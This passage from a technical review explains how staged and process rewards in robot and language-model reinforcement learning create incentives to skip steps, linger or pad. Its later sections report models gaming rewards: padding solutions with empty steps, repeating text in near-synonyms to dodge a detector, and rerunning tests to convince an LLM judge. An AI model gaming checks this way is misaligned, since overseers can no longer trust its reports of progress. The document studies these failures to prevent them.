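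*FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) explains much more fully what happens when parts of a staged reward are missing. Two robot arms had to put a pair of AirPods into their charging case in eight stages: pick up the case, open its lid, fetch the right pod, insert it, fetch the left pod, insert it, close the lid and set the case down. The policy first learned from demonstrations. A critic, a network that estimates the return from each action, then nudged the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

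The reward used the stage and progress estimates of SARM, the model described earlier. For each short sequence of actions, it added three terms:

reward = change in progress + β if the stage label has risen + terminal reward

The bonus β is fixed, and the terminal reward depends on whether the whole task succeeded. Shi and colleagues trained policies on the full reward, the reward without the progress term, the reward without the stage bonus, and the terminal reward alone. The percentages below are the share of episodes in which the robot had completed every stage up to that point, so they can only stay level or fall from one stage to the next.

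| Stage | Full reward | No progress term | No stage bonus | Terminal reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp case | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open case | 96% | 96% | 96% | 80% |
| Grasp right pod | 96% | 92% | 92% | 76% |
| Insert right pod | 96% | 88% | 88% | 72% |
| Grasp left pod | 96% | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| Insert left pod | 92% | 84% | 80% | 64% |
| Close case | 92% | 80% | 76% | 60% |
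| Place case | 92% | 80% | 76% | 60% |

Without the stage bonus, only 76 per cent of episodes reached the end. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the critic no longer strongly favouring finishing a subtask over hovering near its end. *Robo-Dopamine* describes the same kind of stall, but here the policy still received progress increments and a terminal reward. The table does not show hovering directly, though, because it counts both hovering and dropping a pod as not completing the stage. The results without the progress term are identical through the first five stages, and the researchers attribute those to weak guidance within each stage.

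All the figures are multiples of 4 per cent, which fits the 25 trials per method in the paper's main comparison. If the ablation used the same number, there were four fewer successes out of 25 without the stage bonus and three fewer without the progress term. Differences this small could be due to chance.

The strength of the incentive to hover also depends on what "progress" means in the formula. The text describes it as progress within the episode, but a plot caption calls it progress within the stage. If it measures progress through the whole task, moving into the next stage doesn't reduce it. If it restarts at zero in each stage, it drops by about 1 when the robot moves from the end of one stage to the start of the next. The stage bonus would then be needed to offset that drop, and without it the robot would be penalised for every stage it finished.

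### The bypass under a terminal reward alone

With only the terminal reward, the policy instead often skipped all the pod subtasks, grasping the case and putting it straight down. Most of the loss appears at the second stage, where only 80 per cent of episodes continued, compared with 96 per cent for the other three versions. The final 60 per cent is slightly below the 64 per cent for imitation alone, but over 25 trials that would be a difference of one success. The gap between 60 and 92 per cent is harder to attribute to chance.

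Shi and colleagues attribute the bypass to two moments that look alike. The gripper holds a closed case before opening it, and again after the pods are inside. In successful demonstrations, the second moment comes just before the reward. If the critic confuses the two, it will also assign a high value to putting down an empty case. This can happen even with a correct terminal reward, which gives no reward for an empty case. The intermediate rewards help the critic tell the two moments apart. They also make the shortcut less rewarding, since a stage label that jumps from first to last earns one bonus instead of seven. *RoboLongR* addresses the same confusion by training its reward model on the order of stages and giving it a memory of what the robot has already done.

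### A bonus with no charge for going back

The stage bonus in *FlowDPG* rewards a rise in the stage label but does not penalise a fall. A robot that opened the case, closed it again without the pods and reopened it could in principle collect the bonus, β, each time, even though the changes in progress would roughly cancel over each loop. Shi and colleagues report no such behaviour. They do not give the size of β, so it is impossible to work out whether looping would have earned more reward than finishing. Their training keeps the policy close to demonstrations and successful attempts, which contain few such loops.

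*Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, gives each completion bonus only on the first time step when its condition holds. Otherwise, the robot would keep earning the bonus until the time limit for a bulb that stayed in its socket.

*AtomicRL* (2026) builds the stage count into the potential instead of adding a separate bonus. The potential is the number of completed stages plus the completed fraction of the current stage, all divided by the total number of stages. Halfway through the second of three stages, it is 0.5. Completing a stage raises the potential, and losing progress within a stage lowers it.

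### Training progress to fall

A learned reward can penalize lost progress only if the model detects the loss. Models trained on elapsed time tend to keep raising their progress estimates while a robot undoes its work, as described in the previous section. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains on real mistakes without requiring anyone to assign them numerical scores. When a cup slips from a gripper and falls back onto the table, it is hard to decide whether progress is now 0.2 or 0.3, but it is clearly lower than just before the drop.

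Annotators therefore mark where progress stalls, falls or recovers, and training penalises estimates that contradict those marks. If the robot drops the cup and lifts it again, for example, the estimate during the drop must be lower than the estimates before the drop and after the recovery. During a stall, the estimate must stay close to its earlier value. Successful recordings still receive labels based on elapsed time, which set the overall scale.

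Better detection of failures can make stalling worse under a plain increment reward. If the model misses a failed attempt and still estimates progress at 0.85, a robot at 0.9 gains on average by trying to finish as long as the chance of failure is below 2 in 3. If the model detects the failure and lowers the estimate to 0.2, that chance must be below 1 in 8. Nie and colleagues avoid this by using the estimate as a potential, setting it to zero at the end of an episode, and taking the completion reward from the environment rather than their model.

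One study compared versions of a progress model on recordings in which the robot lost progress and never regained it. When the model was trained on elapsed-time labels alone, its estimates agreed with 42 per cent of the marked comparisons. Adding the comparisons to training raised this to 54 per cent, so the model still missed many losses. Training on the comparisons alone reached 59 per cent, but the estimates varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, too little to guide a robot. On four simulated tasks, policies that used the model trained on both averaged 37 per cent success over the course of training, compared with 20 per cent for elapsed-time labels alone.

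Across 40 simulated tasks, final success averaged 62.5 per cent with Event2Reward, 47.5 per cent with *Robo-Dopamine*'s model and 44.4 per cent with a completion reward alone. The comparison with *Robo-Dopamine* is uneven because its model adapted to each task from one demonstration, while Event2Reward used about 20 recordings per task. Nie and colleagues trained each method on real robots for 30 minutes. Average success on three precise insertion tasks was 60.0 per cent with Event2Reward, 37.8 per cent with RoboMeter and 23.3 per cent with a completion reward alone. For each task, a person took about one minute to mark the mistakes in the five flawed recordings.

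## How required steps come to be skipped

An agent has a reason to skip a stage when it can collect the later reward without it, because doing the stage takes time and may fail. Put the drawer robot in front of an open, empty drawer, with the object on the table. It receives 1 when a camera image shows a closed drawer, which ends the episode, and 0.1 for placing the object inside. Placing takes 60 steps and works 70 per cent of the time, closing is immediate, and a failed placement earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the two options return:

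place, then close: 0.7 × 0.99⁶⁰ × (0.1 + 1) = 0.42

close at once: 1

Greater skill would not make the full task return more than closing at once, since a robot that never failed would still receive only 0.60 for the full task. The placement reward would have to exceed 1.6 to reverse the order, and a reward that large would give the robot an incentive to place the object repeatedly. It works better to change the completion check so that it records whether the object went in and gives a reward only if it did. Closing at once then returns 0, and the full task still returns 0.42.

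Some remedies for lingering make skipping worse. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the value of waiting, but it also cuts the full task's return to about 0.001 and leaves the shortcut's return at 1. A penalty of 0.01 per step lowers the full task's return to −0.03 but doesn't affect the shortcut, which takes no time. The shortcut is also easier to learn. Early in training, when perhaps one placement in twenty works, the full task returns 0.03, so the robot may settle on closing the empty drawer before it has learned to place anything.

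Three faults can make the later reward available too soon. The reward may measure a result the robot can achieve without the step, the stage estimator may advance too early, or the current observation may not show what happened before.

### Rewarding a feature that does not require the step

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm learned nothing. They added separate, smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick. In the published version, they counted the brick as grasped once it was 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that it could be there only if the arm was holding it.

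The flipped brick described earlier occurred during the design of these rewards, when the grasping reward used the wrong reference point. Turning a brick upside down raises its bottom face by the height of the brick but leaves its centre at about the same height.

The flip was probably not the most rewarding behaviour. In the published version, a grasped brick earned 0.25 per step and a finished stack earned 1, and arms that stacked reliably collected more than 100 per episode. If the same values applied when the arm flipped the brick, flipping it at step 10 and leaving it that way would have earned 35. The faulty measurement created the shortcut, but the arm presumably kept using it because flipping was much easier to discover than stacking.

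Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the finished stack should also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, but they add that a designer can easily miss one such condition. Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without intermediate rewards. They started training episodes at random points along successful attempts by an already trained arm, so some began with the brick almost in place. The reward for a finished stack was then enough, and the arm learned the task in 1 million steps, compared with just under 10 million when every episode started from the beginning. The designer then has only one condition to get right, but the method requires a person or a trained policy that can already do the task.

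Learned rewards can also measure the wrong feature. In an example from *RoboReward*, the task was to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the attempt ended with the monkey held above the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, scored the attempt 5 out of 5, so a robot trained on that score would have no reason to release the toy.

### A stage estimator that advances too early

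Even when the reward for each stage is sensible, the estimator can wrongly indicate that the robot has reached a later stage. In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at each step before success follows the same formula as *AtomicRL*'s potential: the estimated number of completed stages plus the progress within the current one, divided by the total number of stages. If a task consists of approaching an object, grasping it, moving it and placing it, the robot receives between 0.25 and 0.5 per step while grasping and between 0.5 and 0.75 while moving. If the estimator misclassifies a gripper beside the object as holding it, the robot receives more reward for starting the move with an empty gripper than for any improvement to its grasp.

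A gripper fills only a small part of the camera image, so the estimate can easily move past the grasping stage too early. To prevent this, the researchers added a small network that must detect a stable grasp before the estimate can advance. When they removed it in two simulated tasks, Pick-Place and Coffee-Push, the reward advanced before the robot had a secure hold, which they call "stage leakage". The robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. They ran each version four times. The added network checks only grasps, so it would not prevent an early jump between two other stages.

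*Grana* reduces the effect of a wrong stage estimate without preventing it. During adaptation to a long task, the model also trains on its own wrong choices. If it selects a later subtask than the one in progress, its training target for progress within that subtask is zero. In the airplane assembly described earlier, true progress halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks is 0.72. If the model selects the eighth subtask and gives it zero progress, its overall estimate is 7/9, or 0.78. If it selects the ninth, the estimate is 0.89. A robot rewarded for increases in estimated progress would still gain from causing either error.

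### An observation that does not show the past

A full drawer and an empty one look the same when shut, so a model that scores only the current image must give both the same reward, v. Closing the empty drawer returns v, while the full task returns 0.38 × (0.1 + v), where 0.38 is the chance of a successful placement multiplied by the discount for 60 steps. Skipping the placement is therefore worth more whenever v is above about 0.06.

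Training the model on recordings of empty drawers would lower v, because the model would learn an average of the two cases. But if v fell below 0.06, the robot would gain almost nothing by closing the drawer after storing the object. In this task, a reward function without memory cannot both discourage the shortcut and adequately reward the last step.

An experiment in *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) shows how much the missing history matters. The researchers asked a vision-language model to estimate progress on a grid task in which an agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle. The model saw the frames in random order, so it could not use their position in the video. Over 200 optimal runs, the correlation between its estimates and the true frame order was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. The correlation rose to 0.88 when the researchers coloured visited objects yellow, so that each image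 showed what the agent had already done. It was 0.99 when they split each run at the triangle and had the model score the two parts separately.

Both the agent and the reward model need information about which subgoals have been completed. FlowDPG's policy, for example, often put down an empty case even though its terminal reward was correct. Zhang and colleagues recommend a compact record of which subgoals are completed, which are pending and which the robot has undone. Okudo and Yamada's history-based potentials contain part of such a record, but potentials cannot correct a completion reward that does not take it into account.

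### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) builds a record of the agent's progress into the reward. A reward machine has a finite set of states, each standing for a different point in the task. At every step, an event detector, called a labelling function, lists what has just become true in the environment. The machine's current state and these events determine its next state and the reward. In the paper's example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office. Arriving at the office earns a reward of 1 if the machine is in the state that follows picking up coffee, and nothing otherwise.

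The drawer task can take this form:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed, object not stored | Drawer opens | Open, object outside | 0 |
| Open, object outside | Object goes in | Open, object inside | 0.1 |
| Open, object outside | Drawer closes | Drawer closed, object not stored | 0 |
| Open, object inside | Drawer closes | Done | 1 |
| Open, object inside | Object comes out | Open, object outside | −0.1 |

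Closing an empty drawer returns the machine to its first state and earns no reward, even though the camera image is identical to that of a finished task. The last row prevents the robot from earning the full reward by putting the object in, taking it out again and shutting the drawer.

The agent receives the machine's state along with its ordinary observations. If those observations show the full state of the environment, the agent has all the information that determines the reward, so standard learning algorithms apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that Q-learning with a table of values converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. There is no such guarantee for neural networks. The policy is also optimal only for the reward that the machine gives, so the agent can still exploit a mistakenly omitted transition.

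Knowing the machine can also speed up learning. After each action, an algorithm can work out what the reward would have been in every other machine state. An agent that walks to the office without coffee earns nothing, but the algorithm works out that the same move would have earned 1 with coffee, so the agent still gets practice at the second half of the task.

Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each transition, which can produce a worse overall route. For example, the policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. Popov and colleagues' arm similarly learned to grasp the brick in a way that made stacking impossible.

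### When the event detectors are wrong

If the event detector makes a mistake, the machine moves to the wrong state and later rewards are wrong too. Suppose the detector falsely reports that the object is in the drawer in 1 per cent of the frames in which it is outside, with independent errors. A robot that can observe the machine's state could wait beside the open drawer for a false report and then close the drawer. At γ = 0.99, this gives a return of about 0.55, compared with 0.42 for storing the object.

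Real errors are rarely independent, and treating them as independent causes further problems. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. At one nearby cell containing pyrite, it estimates a 60 per cent chance of gold. An agent that treated any estimate of at least 50 per cent as certain often dug there and went straight to the depot. Its reward during training was correct, but it recorded the same progress on the task after digging up pyrite as after digging up gold.

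A second agent tracked the probability that it had found gold, but it counted every dig as new evidence. After two digs in a cell with an estimated 30 per cent chance of gold, its estimate was 51 per cent, and it kept digging there to raise the estimate further. In a simulated house, where the agent had to make sure the kitchen was clean before leaving, an agent using the same method often stood in the foyer, where it could not see the kitchen, while its estimated probability that all the chores were done kept rising.

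Li and colleagues avoided these errors by estimating the machine's state from the whole history, so that a second look at the same thing did not count twice. Agents using this method did about as well as agents with perfect event detection. The method required a network trained on 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct machine states in every task except mining.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detectors. Their method learns the machine from unreliable event reports, and it performed about as well as hand-written machines.

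In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon used a vision-language model to detect events in images of a simulated robot arm. One version accepted every label from the model as correct. Another tracked the probability of each machine state, using each detector's measured error rates and the scene's physical constraints. For example, a report that a locked drawer is open should not advance the machine. The table shows average success over five training runs.

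| Task | Labels accepted as correct | Probabilities and constraints | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close drawer and window, then lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

A version that used probabilities without the physical constraints did no better than accepting the labels, so the improvement came from the constraints. The closing task remained difficult because only it required recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the states the model labelled least reliably.

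Even a small share of wrong labels can greatly reduce success when subtasks must follow a strict order. In a grid task with rules about which objects to visit first, randomly changing 2 per cent of the labels reduced success from 99 to 55 per cent when the agent accepted the labels as correct. When the agent instead used probabilities and constraints, success fell from 98 to 79 per cent.

### Training a reward model on shuffled stages

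A reward machine requires a person or a language model to write down the stages and events. *RoboLongR* instead uses demonstrations to train a reward model to detect missing prerequisites. Successful demonstrations almost never show a robot doing a later step without the earlier one, so *RoboLongR* creates such examples artificially. It cuts a recording into segments and, half the time, makes a copy with two neighbouring segments swapped. The progress labels stay the same up to the first displaced segment and are zero from then on. For example, a demonstration of opening a drawer, placing an object inside and closing the drawer might become opening, closing, placing, and closing the empty drawer would then be labelled zero.

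The model can only learn from these labels if it has access to earlier frames. It takes the last 100 frames as direct input, and a recurrent network, which updates a stored summary as each frame arrives, carries information from further back. The first of two training rounds cut each recording into equal parts, and the second moved the cuts to places where the model's predicted progress sped up or slowed down. The data consisted of 4,000 recordings of real robots and 20 demonstrations for each of 88 simulated tasks, but only the simulated demonstrations were shuffled.

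For each new task, a policy first imitated 20 demonstrations, then trained by reinforcement learning with the model's progress score as its reward at every step. The environment reported only whether each attempt had succeeded. The program flagged any failed attempt that had scored above 0.65 at some point. After three flagged attempts in a row, one corrective training update pushed the model's scores for all three towards zero.

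The researchers tested the method on 18 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen. Nine had strong dependencies, such as opening a drawer before putting something in it. The other nine, such as setting a table, had weak dependencies, so the order of steps was more flexible. Each figure is an average over 150 trials per task.

| Method | All 18 tasks | Strong dependencies | Weak dependencies |
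|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.8% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for success only | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| ReWiND's reward model | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% |
| Full method | 31.8% | 37.8% | 25.9% |

The gain over ReWiND was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strong dependencies and 4.2 on the others. We would expect this difference if the model had learned to recognise missing prerequisites. But the two groups also require different kinds of manipulation, and success rates don't distinguish missed grasps from skipped steps.

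A test on recordings gives more direct evidence. The researchers reordered the segments of 180 correct demonstrations and compared the average scores of the original and reordered versions. *RoboLongR* scored the original higher in 90 per cent of pairs and ReWiND in 55 per cent, close to chance. Reordering a video also creates sudden jumps, which a model could detect without tracking the order. As a control, the researchers replaced a segment with the matching one from another demonstration. This lowered the average score by only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for reordering, so the jumps alone probably do not explain the result. However, some of the test swaps were of the same kind as those in training, and a robot that skips a step produces a continuous video without such jumps.

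Shuffling helped policy training the most. Without it, average success fell from 31.8 to 24.3 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent without the corrections and 28.9 per cent without the recurrent memory. The memory may have made a fairly small difference because the model still had access to the last 100 frames.

On a real robot, the full method stored an object in a drawer in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 for ReWiND. Across four tasks, it succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and ReWiND in 10 of 40. The total is reasonably strong evidence that the full method does better on these tasks, but ten trials per task are too few to estimate the success rate on any one of them precisely.

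The corrections also lower the scores for steps the robot did correctly, because a failure at the end does not show where the attempt went wrong. For example, if the robot opens the drawer, places the object and then fails to close the drawer, the scores for opening and placing fall too.

The reward can also favour lingering, because it is a level reward and success ends the episode without a completion bonus. With 400 steps left and γ = 0.99, waiting at a score of 0.6 returns about 59. Finishing over the next 30 steps, while the score rises steadily to 1, returns about 21. A robot that waits at 0.6 stays below the 0.65 threshold, so it never triggers a correction. The researchers acknowledge that their reward can favour long, unfinished attempts and that the corrections do not remove this incentive.

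### More than one correct order

Shuffling treats the order in a demonstration as the only correct one. If the demonstrator puts down a plate and then a fork, a shuffled copy with the fork first gets labels of zero, even though the table still ends up set. This may help explain the smaller gain on tasks with weak dependencies. The same labels can penalise a robot for recovering from a mistake. If it shuts the drawer too early, then reopens it and stores the object, it has completed the task, but its attempt begins like a shuffled demonstration.

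Other stage-based rewards have a similar problem. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* describes its method as a poor fit for tasks whose stages can be reordered. *Grana* is more flexible because users can supply the list of subtasks in any valid order. It still measures progress against that order, so a robot that chose a different valid order could appear to have skipped a subtask.

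A reward machine can allow several orders by branching. In another example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent has to bring both coffee and mail to the office. One branch covers getting the coffee first and the other getting the mail first, and the two meet before the delivery. The machine needs a state for every combination of items already done, so the number of states grows quickly with the number of independent items. Five different items require 32 states. If the items are interchangeable, the machine only has to record how many are done, so six states are enough.

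Parac and Ardon tested agents on a task with six objects, two of each colour. The agent had to visit red objects before blue ones and blue before green, but could choose either order within a colour, which left eight valid sequences. In a grid world, agents with a reward machine succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts, while agents whose reward came from a vision-language model judging the whole task almost never succeeded. In a three-dimensional version, where the agent saw only what was in front of it, agents succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts with the machine and at most 25 per cent without it. Experts wrote the machines for these experiments. In a separate test, a language model produced an equivalent machine from a written task description in 114 of 120 runs.

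## Language agents that repeat rewarded steps

A language model can also linger by writing steps that earn reward without bringing its task closer to completion. Because it controls how many steps it writes, it can collect more reward by adding another step, whereas a robot has to wait or go round a loop to collect a reward again.

### How text becomes steps

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

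Designers usually group tokens into larger steps. For maths problems, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step wherever the model leaves a blank line. For an agent that uses tools, such as a search engine or a command line, a step usually consists of reasoning, a tool call and its result.

A process reward is a score for one of these steps, usually from a learned model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, explain that the score can represent either whether the step is correct or how likely it is to lead to the right answer. People or a program can label the training examples. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and marked the latest step as correct if any of the eight attempts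 reached the right answer. A step such as "Let us think carefully" can pass this test without contributing anything, as long as one of the attempts succeeds.

Process rewards are therefore staged rewards, but the stages have no natural boundaries. A model can spread the same solution over four steps or forty, whereas the drawer task always has three stages. Discounting doesn't discourage extra steps either, because nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1, as Yang and colleagues note. The earlier condition for lingering, r > (1 − γ)B, then becomes r > 0, so any positive reward for an extra step makes that step worth writing before finishing, however large the completion bonus.

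### Adding up the scores

Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and gives 0.9 to trivial steps such as restating the question.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Wrong solution with three trivial steps added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
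| A single irrelevant remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the sum, the padded wrong solution scores higher than the correct one. Averaging ranks them correctly, but padding still raises the wrong solution's score. Adding a reward for the right answer only means that the wrong solution needs more padding to win. Gao and colleagues gave success a weight of 5, which would bring the correct solution to 8.6, but eight trivial steps would bring the wrong one to 9.2.

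Experiments in 2024 gave an early demonstration of a language model adding empty steps to collect reward. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems, adding the sum of its step scores to a reward for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and filled up with short, empty steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then single words and an emoji that scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even those low scores added to the total, which reached 146.42. After one pass through the training data, the model got 11.2 per cent of problems right on the MATH benchmark, down from 24.9 per cent before training. When trained with only the reward for correct answers, it reached 30.6 per cent.

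Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the correct solution in the table gets 0 and the wrong one gets −0.6, with or without padding. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one and drops the score of the last step. The middle terms cancel, so the total is always the score of the first step. Padding can't raise that total, although an easy step may still outscore a hard one when the model chooses between them. With both remedies, accuracy rose to 31.4 per cent, so they removed the damage but barely improved on the success reward alone.

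### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Researchers who use process reward models to choose between finished solutions usually rank each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues applied the same rule to training. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. Under this rule, padding leaves the wrong solution in the table at 0.2.

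In practice they use a weighted sum that approximates the minimum. Each score r gets a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so low scores count most. At T = 0.1, the value they used, the sum is 0.201 for the wrong solution and 0.203 for the padded one.

They were trying to prevent a slightly different failure from the one Gao and colleagues saw. Their process reward model gave negative scores to mistakes in calculation but not to general planning. In one training example, the model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps and got the answer wrong. Because the sum credits each step with the rewards that follow, the planning steps still received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the first incorrect step received −1.07. Training on such credit makes planning more likely and solving less likely. One resulting response described seven stages of a trigonometry calculation without putting in any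 numbers. When the minimum replaced the sum, all nine steps in the training example received negative credit, and the first mistake received the most.

Cheng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5 per cent on five maths benchmarks before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30. Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score instead, process rewards alone raised the average to 49.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 for a reward based only on correct answers. Combining the minimum with answers for a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3. Most of that last gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5.

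These scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they leave out what happened later. At around step 270, the model trained on process rewards alone began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that trained without correct answers. They explain that the process reward model reads a response in order, so it scores an opening remark highly without taking into account that nothing follows. Using the minimum doesn't prevent this, as the last row of the table shows, and may make it worse. An extra step can lower a minimum but never raise it, so a short reply has fewer chances to score badly.

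Training compares each attempt with a baseline taken from other attempts at the same problem. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline for every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the model stopped leaving the blank lines that separate steps and wrote each solution as one very long step. The incentive disappeared when they subtracted a baseline for every token instead.

Literal repetition appeared in another run, which combined the minimum with doubled process rewards and some correct answers. From step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses ended in the right answer and received full reward. Training collapsed four steps later. The researchers tried using a program to identify repetitive responses and deny them the reward for correct answers, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the program could not detect.

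### Rerunning tests to satisfy a judge

Tool-using agents can repeat actions as well as text. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software and do other command-line tasks. The agent first writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and checking the fix. A language model translates the plan into Lean, a language for statements that a computer can check, and gives each stage conditions that must hold when it ends. Ordinary code checks some conditions, and another language model judges the rest.

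One of the judge's conditions might be that the agent has repeatedly tried to fix the problem and tested again. An agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times without changing anything in between.

Each step receives 1 or −1 for the outcome of the whole task, plus or minus a smaller amount for the stage it belongs to. Training averages over the steps in a stage instead of summing their rewards. The agent gains from repeating a step when this persuades the judge that the stage is complete, which raises the reward of each step in the stage from 0.5 to 1.5 in a successful attempt and from −1.2 to −0.8 in a failed one. If three reruns are enough to convince the judge, ten earn no more. Capping the total or taking the minimum would therefore not remove the incentive to repeat steps.

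Wang and colleagues instead added a penalty for suspicious tool calls. Six rules cover:

- the third run in a row of the same command
- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that use no tool
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed

A step that breaks a rule receives −1 or less, even in a successful attempt. Following the rules earns nothing, so the agent cannot collect reward from the check itself.

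The researchers trained Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without the penalty, then tested both versions on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Version | Issues resolved | Repeated commands |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% | Baseline |
| Trained without the penalty | 49.4% | 66.8% more than baseline |
| Trained with the penalty | 56.0% | Almost none |

The agent trained without the penalty also made 18.7 per cent more tool calls than the one trained with it. It ran commands that only printed text and repeatedly read the same files, which filled its limited context. The change in repeated commands is direct evidence that the penalty works as intended. The difference in resolved issues, 33 out of 500, is less certain because it comes from a single comparison and training runs can vary.

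The rules can also cover legitimate actions. An agent may need a command that only waits while a server starts, and it has good reason to run a test three times when investigating why the test fails at random. An agent could also evade the rules by adding a meaningless comment to a file between test runs, so that something has technically changed. Wang and colleagues report almost none of the behaviour that their rules cover, which leaves open how often agents evaded them.

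### A history that shows the repetition

Wang and colleagues could write such rules because a language agent's history is text. The log contains every command the agent has run, so a simple program can find exact repeats without a learned model. A camera image of a closed drawer, by contrast, doesn't show how often a robot has opened it.

A judge still has to see the relevant part of the log. Wang and colleagues had a stronger language model check 5,912 stage verdicts from training, and it found 4.8 per cent of them wrong. That rate could rise if an agent learned to exploit the judge, as with robot reward models. The most common cause was that the judge could read only 16,384 tokens at a time and had missed part of the record. Some agents also shorten their own history to save space, and Yang and colleagues describe methods that replace earlier turns with a summary. A summary that mentions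 "several rounds of testing" would not show whether those rounds were real attempts or reruns.

### A collapse with more than one explanation

Step counts can also push agents towards doing too little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one language model alternates between two roles, a planner that decides what to do next and a reasoner that carries it out. After training, the reasoner often returned a blank or copied the planner. Asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "ELLIPSE", the planner overlooked the second E and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoner wrote nothing, and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

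The researchers trace this laziness to a rule that divides each attempt's contribution to training by its number of turns. Each turn in a two-turn success therefore counts twice as much as each turn in a four-turn success, which favours short exchanges. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

They also scored each turn with a process reward model to see whether the reasoner would contribute more. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking. Their evidence is a training curve, which shows that performance fell but not what the agents were doing. They give no examples of padded turns and don't compare process scores with correct answers. The same system also collapsed without process rewards, after 150 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20 steps with a 3-billion-parameter one.

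The collapse may have another cause, because their formula adds the process score to the importance ratio instead of to the reward. This ratio is the probability that the updated model writes a turn, divided by the previous version's probability, so it starts near 1. Training stops reinforcing a turn from a successful attempt once the ratio passes a limit, typically around 1.2, and a process score of 0.9 puts it at 1.9 from the start. If the code follows the formula, the model would learn nothing from well-scored turns in successful attempts, but training would still make turns in failed attempts less likely. The score itself would not reward high-scoring turns, because it enters the formula as a constant. Training could then collapse without any reward hacking. The experiment shows that this way of adding process scores failed, but it is weak evidence about process rewards in general.

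### Potential-based shaping over a text history

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that potential-based shaping applies to language agents under the same conditions as before. A potential that depends on past steps needs no extra memory, because the state already contains the whole history.

Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 for fixing a bug, and its potential rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when it finds the faulty line. At γ = 1, finding the line earns a shaping reward of 0.4, and rerunning a test afterwards earns 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The drawer robot received a small penalty for each step of waiting because of discounting. Without discounting, shaping neither rewards nor penalizes extra steps, so the designer still needs a length limit or a small penalty per step to discourage them.

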